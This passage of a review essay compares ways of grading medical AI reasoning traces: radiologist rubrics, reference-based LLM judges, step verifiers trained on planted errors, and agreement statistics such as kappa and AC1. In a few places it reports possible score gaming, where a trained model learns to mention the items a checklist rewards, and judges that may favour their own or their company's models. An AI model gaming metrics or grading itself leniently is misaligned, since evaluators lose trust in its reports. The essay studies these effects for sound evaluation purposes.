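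| Factuality: number of invented findings | None | One, minor | One or two | Three or four | More than five |
| Spatial localization: whether places and sides are right | Fully accurate | Mostly correct | About half correct | Frequent errors | Mostly incorrect |

The mean grades were:

| Scale | Radiologists | GPT 5.2 | MedGemma 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 4.67 | 4.25 | 4.17 | 4.03 |
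| Causal support | 4.84 | 4.37 | 3.99 | 4.26 |
| Factuality | 4.88 | 4.19 | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Spatial localization | 4.88 | 3.79 | 4.34 | 3.50 |
| Overall | 4.81 | 4.14 | 4.13 | 3.89 |

GPT 5.2 and MedGemma 1.5 are nearly tied overall, and they are close on comprehensiveness and factuality. But GPT 5.2 scores 0.38 points higher on causal support (how well a model argues for its findings) and 0.55 points lower on localization (how well it says where they are), and the 95% confidence intervals are well apart in both cases. A physician who wants a trace to direct her to the right part of the image should prefer MedGemma 1.5, but she couldn't tell that from the overall scores. Sharma and colleagues point out that the rankings may not hold for newer models, but there is still good reason to report each scale separately, because two models with nearly the same average can have opposite strengths.

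The averages also hide differences between normal and abnormal X-rays. GPT 5.2 scored 4.20 for localization on normal X-rays and 3.42 on abnormal ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.07 to 2.96, while MedGemma 1.5 rose from 4.03 to 4.62. Normal X-rays have few findings to misplace, so abnormal ones test localization better. MedGemma 1.5 scored lower for factuality on normal X-rays (3.74) than on abnormal ones (4.47), because it was more likely to invent findings on normal X-rays.

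The overall means therefore depend on the researchers' decision to make half the X-rays normal. If 90% had been normal and each model's mean for each type of X-ray had stayed the same, GPT 5.2 would have scored 4.12 for localization and MedGemma 1.5 4.09. MedGemma 1.5's clear lead on that scale would have become a slight deficit.

The radiologists' lead over all three models is harder to interpret because the radiologists had help that the models lacked. They spent a median of 5.3 minutes on each trace, and the platform let them open the original report after about two minutes. A panel of 20 board-certified radiologists then reviewed their traces. The comparison shows that the dataset's traces were better than the models', which matters to anyone who wants to train a model on the dataset's traces. It is weaker evidence of how well a radiologist reasons from the image alone.

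### Grading a model that inspects one region at a time

Graded scales can also show which part of a single model's reasoning needs work. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, built a chest X-ray model called ARIVE. Each time the model outputs a region's name and a box around it, the system crops that region and feeds the crop back to the model before it continues its trace. It ends by writing the findings section of a report.

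One experienced radiologist graded 100 reasoning traces from ARIVE, covering 80 patients, on four scales from 1 to 5: factual correctness, accuracy of anatomical locations, quality of expression, and traceability, meaning whether a reader can trace the main judgments in the final report back to the trace. The same radiologist had graded finished reports from several sources with the source concealed. Concealment did not apply to the traces because they all came from ARIVE.

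The radiologist gave 90% of the traces the top grade for traceability, but only 50% the top grade for localization. The mean grades were 4.90 for traceability, 4.87 for factual correctness, 4.67 for expression and 4.30 for localization. The radiologist attributed the lower localization grades partly to crops that cut off some of the left lung or the heart. A developer can use that feedback to improve the boxes without changing the rest of the reasoning.

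Huang and colleagues also measured traceability with a language model, which extracted 597 claims from the final reports and checked each against the corresponding trace. The traces fully supported 572 claims (95.8%), partly supported 23 and contradicted two. The model also extracted 449 findings that the traces described as present or possible. The reports fully kept 412 of these (91.8%), partly kept 14 and omitted 23, including five mentions of pneumonia. Together with the radiologist's grades, these results are fairly good evidence that ARIVE's traces and reports correspond.

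Agreement between the trace and the model's report isn't evidence that either is true. In one published case, the trace describes the heart as mildly enlarged and the model's report repeats this, although the radiologist's original report mentions no enlargement. The consistency measure would count the claim as fully supported. The trace does show a reviewer which box accompanies the claim, so she can check it.

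To see whether traces help with such checks, the radiologist reviewed ARIVE's reports on the same 100 cases twice, first without the traces and two weeks later with them. They found clinically significant errors in 8 reports the first time and 11 the second, and the median review time rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. The traces may have helped the radiologist find errors in three more reports, but seeing the reports a second time and spending longer on them could also explain the increase.

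### What a high grade can hide

Most of these grades are close to the top of the scale, which leaves little room to tell good traces from better ones. On abnormal X-rays, the radiologists' traces in the study by Sharma and colleagues averaged exactly 5.00 for factuality, so every grade was a 5. *Intelligence without intuition* (2026), a study of language models' reasoning about low-back pain, shows the same problem in another field. In the first stage of diagnosis, expert clinicians gave all three models median ratings of 8 ("competent") or 9 ("proficient"), with no significant differences between the models. Yet the experts identified weaknesses in logical coherence, which whole-trace rating is supposed to capture.

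The results of Huang and colleagues suggest that a trace can get a high grade despite an error that matters to the patient. The radiologist gave 99 of the 100 traces a 4 or 5 for factual correctness, but found clinically significant errors in 11 of the reports on the same cases. At least ten of those reports must have followed a trace with a 4 or 5. Some of the errors may have been omissions, or may have been introduced only when the model wrote the report. But because the reports followed the traces so closely, some errors were probably already in the traces. The mean of 4.87 implies that about 88 traces received a 5, so the traces behind the faulty reports could be mostly those that received a 4. In that case the grades did reflect the errors, but a reader who takes 4 to mean "good" would not realize it.

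The strictness of a grade depends on what the scale measures. When the same radiologist graded ARIVE's finished reports on another 100 cases, from "unusable" to "directly usable", the mean was 3.47. Even the original reports by radiologists averaged 3.88. A usability grade takes into account what a report omits, whereas a trace can be factually correct and say very little.

That difference matters most for a model that reports very few findings. In a second test, Sharma and colleagues had three attending radiologists grade traces from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. On one set of 300 X-rays, a text-matching program credited the model with the right finding in only 1.3% of the abnormal cases. The model's traces still averaged 4.29 for causal support and 4.17 for localization, though only 3.00 for factuality. A trace that misses the disease has fewer findings to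 support or locate. The radiologists did not grade comprehensiveness in this test, and such a model would probably have scored lowest on that scale.

*Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* points to a similar gap in breast imaging. The radiologist's rubric covered whether a model interpreted each feature in line with the BI-RADS guideline, whether it combined the features coherently, and whether its final category followed from them. Two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and MedGemma-4B, scored between 90% and 100% on all three, but on ultrasound they detected only 30% and 35% of the cancers. The researchers suggest that relying less on the image may go along with greater coherence, because a model can choose the features that make the simplest explanation and avoid conflicting evidence. With only 20 graded cases, this remains a hypothesis,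 but it is a serious concern for anyone who thinks of reasoning mainly as a connected argument. Coherence should be rewarded only if another scale checks the argument's premises against the image.

Several scales help only if raters score each one separately. A rater who is impressed by a clear, well-organised trace may score it higher on every scale, which psychologists call a halo effect. The opposite strengths of GPT 5.2 and MedGemma 1.5 show that the radiologists were not just giving one overall impression four times, but a weaker halo effect could still have narrowed the differences. The rubric also mixes qualities. Its top grade for comprehensiveness requires the absence of meaningful errors, so an invented finding can lower a trace's score on two scales. Researchers could ask raters to grade one quality at a time, but each rater would then have to read every trace four times.

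Averaging also hides how errors are distributed across traces. A mean factuality grade of 4 could come from a model that invents one minor finding in every trace, or from one that invents nothing in three quarters of its traces and more than five findings in each of the rest, since three 5s and a 1 also average 4. The second model is far more dangerous to a physician who has come to trust it. Publishing the distribution of grades, as Huang and colleagues did, would reveal the difference. The rubric's steps are also uneven. A single invented finding can get a 4 or a 3, depending on whether the rater thinks it minor, and there is no grade for exactly five invented findings.

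Even with a full distribution of grades, a developer can't tell which sentence was false. A factuality grade of 4 means that the trace contains one minor invention, but someone has to reread the trace alongside the X-ray to find it. The raters have already found it by the time they choose the grade, so they could mark the sentence on the form. Jin and colleagues came close to this by requiring a written reason for every grade below correct.

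## The case for automatic grading with physicians' references and labels

Whether physicians label steps or grade whole traces, their work covers only the traces they read. Each new version of a model produces new traces, so the grading has to be repeated. Supporters of automatic grading want physicians' work to be reusable. Physicians could write down the reasoning a good trace should contain, or mark the errors in a large collection of traces, and software could use these references and labels to grade every later trace.

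Grading by software is also cheap. Zhou and colleagues paid about 80 cents for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to do grading that took experts more than a working week. They could spend physicians' time on the references instead. Two physicians independently annotated each question, and a third settled disagreements. A study in which physicians must read every trace can rarely give each trace that much attention.

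The case for automatic grading is stronger in training, because a model in training can write far more traces than physicians could read. Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ChestX-Reasoner*, trained a chest X-ray model partly by rewarding it for findings in its traces that matched sentences from radiologists' reports. The radiologists had written those reports as part of their ordinary work, so the developers could use physicians' judgements in training without asking for new ones.

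### Scoring a trace against a reference

MedThink-Bench, the text-only question set that Zhou and colleagues built, has a reference trace for each question, which experts divided into steps. An LLM judge receives the question, the model's whole trace and one reference step, and decides whether the trace supports that step. It repeats this for every step in the reference. The score is

> reference steps that the trace supports ÷ all reference steps

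If the reference has five steps and the trace supports four of them, the score is 0.8. Completeness, which the physicians in the DeepMedix-R1 study recorded as a yes or a no, becomes a count. The method also avoids having to cut the model's trace into steps, since the judge compares each reference step with the whole trace. (The division of the reference still matters, but it is the same for every model.)

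A model can score well on a count of supported reasoning steps and still answer many questions wrong. Experts who scored traces in a similar way gave the highest mean, 0.759, to MedGemma-27B, which answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 69.2%, but a lower reasoning score. This may be partly because some of its right answers rested on flawed reasoning, but o3 may also have written out less of its reasoning, and traces that spell out every step score higher on such a count.

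Fan and colleagues score chest X-ray traces with a measure they call RadRScore. GPT-4o, an older and larger OpenAI model, extracts the findings from the model's trace, from a reference trace and from the radiologist's full report. The score is the mean of three shares:

- Factuality is the share of the trace's findings that agree with the report.
- Completeness is the share of the reference's findings that appear in the trace.
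- Effectiveness is the share of the trace's findings that appear in the reference.

Suppose the question is whether a patient has pneumonia, and the reference lists five findings. A model's trace contains four. Two of them, a pale area in the right lower lung and the absence of fluid, are in both the reference and the report. The third, an old rib fracture, is in the report but not in the reference, because it has nothing to do with pneumonia. The fourth, an enlarged heart, is in neither. Factuality is 3/4, completeness is 2/5 and effectiveness is 2/4, so RadRScore is (0.75 + 0.40 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.55.

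The rib fracture is true but irrelevant, so it should lower only effectiveness, and it does. The enlarged heart is a false finding and lowers both effectiveness and factuality. RadRScore therefore penalises a false finding twice, as grading each step with two labels also can.

Effectiveness is a strict version of relevance, because a finding counts only if it belongs to one known solution. Physicians in the DeepMedix-R1 study judged 96% of steps relevant. ChestX-Reasoner, the model Fan and colleagues trained, scored between 0.415 and 0.698 for effectiveness, depending on the task. The models and questions differ, but the stricter definition probably accounts for at least some of the gap.

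Factuality measures agreement with the report. Fan and colleagues count a normal finding as correct if the report doesn't mention it, because they assume that radiologists often leave out what is normal but rarely miss what is abnormal. If a radiologist did overlook a small nodule, a model would lose marks for finding it and gain them for writing "no nodule".

GPT-4o produced the references from the reports. Radiologists then rated the test references on a scale from −10 to 10, with averages between 7.25 and 7.97, and the researchers removed any that scored below 5 on any criterion. ChestX-Reasoner's overall RadRScore was 0.531, against 0.349 for the model it was built from. Scores differed widely by criterion. Factuality ranged from 0.588 to 0.778 across tasks, while completeness was only 0.240 on yes-or-no questions and no higher than 0.520 on any task.

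The checklist in *OpenMedReason* separates what a trace mentions from what it gets right. Each item has a neutral topic, such as "pleural effusion", and a claim, such as "there is no pleural effusion". A trace that reports an effusion has addressed the topic and made a false claim about it. The judge gives each item 0 points for presence if the trace doesn't mention the topic, 1 if it does so vaguely and 2 if it does so clearly. Presence (*P*) is the share of the possible points. Correctness (*C*) is the share of the mentioned items that the trace gets right. The researchers calculate both for perception, medical knowledge and reasoning, then combine them:

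> TraceScore = (*P*<sub>perception</sub> × *C*<sub>perception</sub> + *P*<sub>knowledge</sub> × *C*<sub>knowledge</sub> + *P*<sub>reasoning</sub> × *C*<sub>reasoning</sub>) / 3

Suppose a checklist has four items on perception. A trace covers two clearly and one vaguely but omits the fourth, so it earns 5 of 8 points and *P* is 0.625. Two of the three items it covers are correct, so *C* is 0.667, and the perception score is the product, 0.417. If the trace covers every knowledge item clearly and correctly, it scores 1 for knowledge. If it includes one of two required inferences correctly and omits the other, it scores 0.5 for reasoning. TraceScore is the average, (0.417 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.64.

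The perception score multiplies the share of required observations a model mentions by the share of those it gets right, so a model can make up for errors by mentioning more. The model the researchers trained on their own data scored 65.2%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 61.9%. It mentioned more of the required observations (74.3% against 67.9%) but got a smaller share of those right (87.8% against 91.1%). A physician who worries mainly about false statements might reasonably prefer GPT-5 mini.

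TraceScore drops sharply when a model loses the image. With blank images, GPT-5 mini's TraceScore fell by more than a third, from 70.9% to 44.2%, while its accuracy fell by about a quarter, from 67.7% to 50.4%. The score for medical knowledge fell least, as expected, since a model can state general facts about a disease without seeing the patient.

Physicians had only a small part in this benchmark. A medical vision-language model drafted the reference traces from published articles and the correct answers. GPT-5 mini edited the drafts, and GPT-5 checked them. One internist then reviewed a random sample of 100 cases and found the reasoning faithful to the source in all of them. GPT-5 mini also wrote the checklists and graded the traces, including its own. When the researchers replaced it as judge with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the ranking stayed the same and no score moved by more than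 4.3 points, so favouritism in the grading probably doesn't explain the ranking. Bias from training is harder to rule out, because the winning model had trained on traces from the same process that produced the references and may have learned to mention the kinds of thing that the checklists contain.

The table compares these measures with the criteria of the DeepMedix-R1 study.

| Measure | Relevance | Correctness | Completeness |
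|---|---|---|---|
| MedThink-Bench | Not scored | Only where a statement bears on a reference step | Share of reference steps that the trace supports |
| RadRScore | Effectiveness | Factuality, judged against the report | Share of reference findings in the trace |
| OpenMedReason-Bench | Not scored | Share of mentioned checklist items that are right | Presence |

MedThink-Bench and OpenMedReason-Bench score a trace by whether it contains each item in the reference. Neither formula includes anything else in the trace, so a trace could cover every item, add three invented findings and still get full marks. The physicians in the DeepMedix-R1 study would have failed the steps containing those findings, and the trace's RadRScore would also fall. Anyone who uses the first two measures therefore needs a separate count of false statements.

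### When a different line of reasoning loses marks

Suppose an X-ray shows a pneumothorax in a patient lying on her back. In the reference trace, a physician points out a thin line along the edge of the lung, notes that no blood vessels are visible beyond it, and concludes that air has escaped into the space between the lung and the chest wall. A model reaches the same conclusion from another sign of a pneumothorax in a patient lying down, an unusually deep and dark corner between the ribs and the diaphragm.

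By MedThink-Bench's formula, this trace supports one of the three reference steps. Its RadRScore completeness is also one third, and its effectiveness is one half because the deep corner isn't in the reference. If the report doesn't mention the corner either, factuality falls to one half too, although the observation is true. The checklist in *OpenMedReason* is a little less strict. The trace would lose both perception items but could keep credit for its inference, because the judge checks whether an inference follows from the trace's own premises.

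A physician reading the trace would probably have accepted it. Experts could write several references for each question, but that would use up the time the method is supposed to save, and nobody can list every sound argument in advance. It is unclear how often models lose marks this way. The risk is probably small for a question about where a tube ends, and larger for a difficult diagnosis that a physician could reach through several lines of reasoning.

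### Labelling errors once

A reference applies to only one question, so it can't help grade a trace about a new patient. Labelled errors can help grade one if developers use them to train a step verifier, a model that recognises errors in general. Researchers call it a process reward model because its grade for each step can serve as a reward in training.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEDPRMBENCH*, built a large set of labelled errors for this purpose. They took medical questions from seven existing collections, with correct reasoning written by experts or language models. They then used language models to insert errors of 14 types into copies of that reasoning.

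| Group | Planted errors |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | A redundant step; a circular argument |
| Soundness | A false medical fact; a contradiction; advice that ignores the patient's circumstances; an overconfident claim; a missing safety check; an invented detail; a reversed order of cause or time |
| Sensitivity | A missing prerequisite; a distracting detail; dismissal of other possibilities; a wrong number; too short a list of possible diagnoses |

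In one corrupted trace, step 5 contains an invented test result for AFP, a protein that some tumours release into the blood. Steps 8 and 9 repeat the error, but the final diagnosis, a tumour called an immature teratoma, is still correct.

A program compared each corrupted trace with the original to confirm which steps had changed. 86 physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed 14,982 candidates, and a second physician checked almost every review. The test set has 113,910 labelled steps.

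The researchers accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they dropped 1,600 candidates whose corrections didn't pass. This presumably removed some physicians' mistakes. But it also let the models overrule physicians who saw something the models didn't, and those cases would have been the most useful for training a verifier to catch what models miss.

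Zheng and colleagues trained a verifier on 6,870 further questions, starting from Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba. In matched comparisons, physician review increased a verifier's detection rate for erroneous steps by 6.55 percentage points and cut false alarms on error-free traces from 5.6% to 2.1%. A stricter verifier usually catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, so the improvement in both is good evidence that physicians' labels are worth paying for even when language models can produce plausible ones.

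The main measure, PRMScore, averages two scores, one for finding erroneous steps and one for recognising correct ones. The trained verifier scored 86.6%, compared with 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the best of 20 models that were given only a prompt. The verifier had an advantage because the errors in its training set and in the test were planted by the same process. Errors that models make on their own may look different. The verifier also takes only text as input, so it can't check whether a step matches an X-ray.

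A combined score can also hide how a verifier fails. The medical models TxGemma and HuatuoGPT-o1 had almost identical PRMScores (57.7% and 57.9%), but TxGemma found the first error in 47% of the corrupted traces and HuatuoGPT-o1 in only 26%.

#### What types and severity add to a yes or no

The trained verifier scored 86.6%, but it failed to catch nearly half of the missing prerequisites and about a third of the missing safety checks. With only a label of correct or incorrect, this weakness would have been hidden and the score would have looked close to good enough. An omission, such as a skipped allergy check before a prescription, leaves no false sentence in the trace, so the verifier has to detect that a later step depends on something that isn't there.

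The error types also help developers choose which training examples to add, which yes-or-no labels alone wouldn't do. When the researchers included training examples of these two errors, the verifier's detection rate rose by 7.4 points for missing prerequisites and 20.2 points for missing safety checks.

The severity grades are less useful. A rule assigns each corrupted trace one of four grades, from minor to critical, based on how much of the reasoning the error disrupts and how important the affected step is. 97.3% of the test traces fall in the top two grades, so the grades hardly distinguish one trace from another. They also describe how the researchers built the error, whereas a physician would judge severity by what might happen to the patient.

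Errors that models make on their own seem to be milder than planted ones. In the study by Yao and colleagues, only 12% of the erroneous steps were critical to the diagnosis, though the two studies define importance differently. Still, a verifier trained mostly on serious planted errors may do worse on subtle ones.

Some statements are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two physicians labelled 305 segments of reasoning about 40 real cases in children's urology. They could label a segment as correct, incorrect, partially true, or hedging or inconclusive. The extra labels would have helped with the doubtful step about effusions in the DeepMedix-R1 trace about the two tubes.

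Kohli and colleagues then merged the labels back into two. A segment passed only if it was clearly correct, because they argued that a physician should review anything else before relying on it. This rule is sensible for safety, but it counts expressions of doubt as failures even when the evidence is inconclusive and doubt is appropriate.

### Whether a language model can stand in for a physician

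Kohli and colleagues used those labels to test LLM judges that had no reference. The published rates imply that the physicians had failed 145 of the 305 segments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 41% of these, GPT-5.4-mini caught 43%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 15%. The weakest judge, Qwen3-30B, caught 4%, or six segments. Nearly all the judges passed at least 90% of the segments the physicians had passed, but a judge that passed every segment would also have done so.

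Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring rule. The judges had to label each segment correct or incorrect, so a judge that accepted a reasonable hedge as correct was scored as missing a fault. The subject also seems to matter. GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of the faulty steps in olympiad mathematics, twice its rate in urology, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 46%, about the same as in urology.

Kohli and colleagues propose using the language model only to judge whether a set of earlier statements supports a later one. A fixed search procedure then checks whether each segment has an unbroken chain of support leading back to the facts of the case. This caught between 51% and 64% of the faulty segments, depending on the model, but it passed only 52% to 59% of the good ones. Random guessing would get about 50% of each. The method also can't detect a false premise if everything after it follows logically.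 It does show which claims in a trace have no earlier support, and some reviewers may find that useful whatever the score.

An automatic judge may give sensible grades on average and still fail to distinguish good reasoning from better reasoning. In *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning traces explaining the treatment plans of 200 fertility patients. The model did this for each patient with no examples, with five randomly chosen examples containing brief reasoning, and with six examples that physicians had selected to cover different treatments and explained thoroughly. Two fertility specialists graded all 600 traces from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. GPT-4o graded the same traces by the same criteria, with no reference trace.

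| Examples in the prompt | Specialists: logic | Use of information | Clinical accuracy | GPT-4o: logic | Use of information | Clinical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.18 | 4.30 | 3.85 | 4.00 | 3.98 | 3.96 |
| Random | 4.31 | 4.42 | 3.91 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.98 |
| Selected | 4.56 | 4.66 | 4.18 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.98 |

The specialists graded the traces with selected examples significantly higher on every scale. Their clinical accuracy grades did not differ significantly between random examples and no examples. GPT-4o gave practically everything a 4. Its mean clinical accuracy grade over the three methods was 3.97 and the specialists' was 3.98, so a study that reported only those averages would have shown an almost perfect match.

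In one case, both partners carried the same harmful gene variant, so their embryos needed genetic testing. When given random examples or none, the model reasoned that ordinary in vitro fertilisation would do, because the man's sperm was normal. But genetic testing requires injecting a single sperm into each egg, to keep stray DNA out of the sample. The specialists could see this mistake, but a reader without their knowledge could easily miss it, because the argument is fluent and would be right for many couples.

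#### What a reference changes

The best evidence for LLM judges comes from Zhou and colleagues, who had GPT-4o-mini score reasoning traces from 12 models with and without the experts' reference steps. They then compared its scores with experts' scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.87 with the references, depending on the model, and between 0.01 and 0.27 without them. Older measures that count shared words or compare meanings reached 0.45 at most.

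References also corrected the judge's leniency. The experts' mean scores for the 12 models ranged from 0.453 to 0.759, and the judge's scores with references ranged from 0.482 to 0.769. Without references, the judge scored every model between 0.823 and 0.907, and its ranking of the models was almost unrelated to the experts' ranking.

The choice of judge also affects scores, even with references. Most of the larger judges scored one model's traces between 0.522 and 0.553, while three small Llama judges scored the same traces between 0.704 and 0.891. Rewording the judge's instructions made little difference, with scores staying between 0.538 and 0.567. A developer who picks a small judge to save money may therefore get inflated scores.

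The experts' scores may not have been independent of the written reference. Zhou and colleagues say in one place that experts decided for themselves which steps a question required, and in another that experts checked whether each step of the reference was present. If the experts checked against the reference, they and the judge were using the same list, and both would have taken marks off a trace with a sound alternative argument. Their agreement would then show that software can match traces to the list, but not that the list was a fair standard.

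The judge also made mistakes on individual steps. The experts didn't credit about 15% of the steps it credited, and it missed about 16% of the steps they did credit. In one case, it credited an idea that was raised in the trace but later rejected. Many of these mistakes cancel out over 500 questions, so a model's average grade can be accurate even when the grade for a single trace is not.

A harder test is whether a judge detects errors that could hurt a patient. *BrainTRACE* (Lan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of questions about brain MRI scans taken over months or years. Part of the set breaks each patient's history into six linked questions, from where the abnormality is to what the whole series means. The "steps" are a model's answers to those questions, whereas other studies grade sentences within one trace. GPT-4o judged each answer against a reference answer, a list of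 required facts and a list of errors that should make the answer fail.

Two neuroradiologists independently graded 60 of these steps and flagged those with a critical error. The first flagged 31 and the second 28. The judge flagged only 15, all of which both physicians had also flagged, so it raised no false alarms but caught only 48.4% of the first physician's critical errors and 53.6% of the second's. Among the 45 steps that the judge did not flag, the first physician found critical errors in 16 and the second in 13, or roughly a third.

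The same judge did better on a quality scale from 1 to 5. Its weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.74 with the first neuroradiologist and 0.65 with the second. Those figures alone could make the judge seem ready for use.

The results probably differ from MedThink-Bench's because the tasks differ. Checking whether a trace contains an item from a reference is fairly easy, but critical errors are harder to check for because no list covers all the ways of misreading a scan. The samples also differ greatly in size. Lan and colleagues' sample has only ten patients, and they present it as a check on agreement. The estimate of about half could easily be off by fifteen points or more.

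#### Old judges and related judges

Most of these results come from older judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced several times. This limitation applies to the good result of Zhou and colleagues as well as the poor results of Liu and colleagues and Lan and colleagues. A current model might detect the mistake about sperm injection.

Newer judges still have this problem. Kohli and colleagues tested judges that included models from 2026, and even the best missed more than half of the faulty segments, although several were smaller, cheaper versions and none had a reference. GPT-5.4, a stronger model that also had no reference, did much worse than the small verifier that Zheng and colleagues had trained on physicians' labels. None of these experiments tested how well a leading 2026 model finds critical errors in reasoning about images when it has a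 physician's reference, the setup that supporters of automatic grading would most like to rely on.

A judge may also grade models from its own company more leniently. Lan and colleagues had three judges grade the same 52 answers from GPT-5.4. GPT-4o, from the same company, passed 17 of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each passed 8. The judges differed less on answers from Claude and Gemini models. With so few answers, this is only a warning, but using a judge from a different company is an easy precaution.

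How much of a physician's time a judge can save depends on the purpose. To rank a dozen models by how much of the expected reasoning they cover, a developer could use a capable judge with good references and have physicians check a sample. A hospital looking for critical errors would need physicians to read everything the judge had passed. In the sample of Lan and colleagues, physicians would still have had to read 45 of the 60 steps, a saving of 25%, compared with the nearly 99% suggested by the running times on MedThink-Bench.

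## Whether physicians agree with one another

Researchers use physicians' labels to score models and to test automatic judges. If another physician would often give the opposite label for the same X-ray, a model's score depends on who graded it. When two physicians disagree about whether a step is true, either one of them is wrong or the question is unclear. Agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, though, because both physicians can make the same mistake.

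### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

Raw agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. If two physicians each label the same 100 steps and agree on 90, raw agreement is 0.90.

Some of that agreement would occur even if neither physician looked at the X-ray. Two physicians who each pass 80% of steps at random will both pass 64% of them and both fail 4%, so they will agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

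> kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

*A* is raw agreement and *C* is the agreement that chance would produce. If one rater passes a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of the items and the other passes *p*<sub>2</sub>, then

> *C* = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)

With raw agreement of 0.90 and chance agreement of 0.68, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means agreement below it.

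AC1, by the statistician Kilem Gwet, puts a different estimate of chance into the same formula. For yes-or-no labels, it takes the average *p* of the two pass rates and sets

> *C* = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

In the same example, chance agreement *C* is 0.32 and AC1 is 0.58 / 0.68, or 0.85. Gwet assumes that raters guess only when they are unsure, and that a lopsided set of labels suggests they were sure about most items. Chance agreement in AC1 is therefore highest, at 0.5, when passes and failures are equally common. As the labels become more uniform, it falls towards 0, whereas chance agreement in kappa rises towards 1.

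Other studies need variants of these measures. Weighted kappa suits two raters who use a graded scale, because it gives partial credit for grades that are close. Fleiss' kappa suits more than two raters, and different people can rate different items. AC2 is a weighted version of AC1 for graded scales. The intraclass correlation suits numerical grades and estimates how much of their variation comes from differences between the traces themselves.

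### When nearly all the labels are the same

The choice between kappa and AC1 matters most when raters pass almost every step. In each row of this table, two physicians label the same 100 steps, pass the same number of them and give the same label to 90.

| Steps each physician passes | Steps both fail | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 15 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 90 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
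| 95 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

Raw agreement stays the same, kappa falls below zero and AC1 rises. Some researchers regard this fall as a defect of kappa. In the fertility study, Liu and colleagues call it a "well-described statistical paradox" and treat kappa as a secondary measure because most of their specialists' grades were 4 or 5. On this view, a physician may pass 95% of steps because 95% of them are good. Kappa is calculated as if physicians would pass the same share without seeing the X-ray, so it discounts agreement that they may have reached by examining it.

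The opposing view is that a low kappa reflects a real problem with the labels. In the last row, each physician fails five steps, with no overlap, so a developer who wants to know which steps to fix gets two different lists. The AC1 of 0.89 does not reflect this. AC1 also assumes that lopsided labels come from confident raters, but they may come from a careless one. If one physician passes 93 of 100 steps and another passes all 100 without reading them, kappa is 0 and AC1 is 0.92.

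Sharma and colleagues found evidence that rare labels alone don't explain low kappas. They used a large set of chest X-ray readings to measure how well radiologists agreed about 14 categories of finding. Kappa was 0.70 for fractures and 0.60 for lung lesions, though both were uncommon, and only 0.23 for a mixed category of pleural abnormalities. They conclude that unclear definitions were the main source of disagreement.

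AC1 and kappa are both valid but measure different things. AC1 is closer to measuring how often a second physician would confirm a typical label, while kappa is closer to measuring whether two physicians pick out the same exceptions. When exceptions are few, a low kappa may mean that physicians can't recognise them or that the sample contains too few to tell. The number of items that both physicians graded as failing is often more informative than either coefficient.

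### Recalculating agreement in the DeepMedix-R1 study

Zhu and colleagues call the agreement between their two groups of physicians "relatively high", with figures from 0.710 to 0.919 across the criteria. The recalculation here assumes that these figures are raw agreement. The completeness figure, 0.745, is too high to be kappa or AC1, which could not exceed 0.26 and 0.65 respectively given the groups' pass rates. The recalculation also treats each group as one rater and weights the two models equally for relevance, correctness and completeness.

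The table gives the share of steps or traces that each group passed and, for the two preferences, the share of cases in which it chose DeepMedix-R1. These rates limit how high or low raw agreement can be. Agreement is lowest when the two groups never fail the same item, and highest when the stricter group fails everything that the more lenient group fails.

| Criterion | Group 1 rate | Group 2 rate | Raw agreement | Possible range | Kappa | AC1 |
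|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.931 | 0.989 | 0.919 | 0.921–0.942 | −0.04 | 0.91 |
| Correctness | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.504–0.960 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Completeness | 0.693 | 0.939 | 0.745 | 0.632–0.755 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Grounded preference | 0.810 | 0.732 | 0.776 | 0.542–0.923 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Overall preference | 0.738 | 0.745 | 0.710 | 0.483–0.993 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

Relevance has the highest raw agreement and the lowest kappa. The rates and the raw agreement also determine how often the groups failed the same items:

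| Criterion | Both pass | Only group 1 fails | Only group 2 fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 92% | 7% | 1% | About 0% |
| Correctness | 64% | 14% | 10% | 13% |
| Completeness | 69% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

#### Relevance

Agreement on relevance is about as low as the pass rates allow, so the two groups hardly ever marked the same step irrelevant. If traces had four steps on average, group 1 marked about 116 of 1,680 steps irrelevant and group 2 marked about 18. By chance, the groups would have both marked only about one step, so an overlap of zero isn't meaningfully worse than chance. But such a result is no evidence that the physicians could recognise an irrelevant step. If group 2 had passed every step without reading it, raw agreement would have been 0.931, higher than the published figure.

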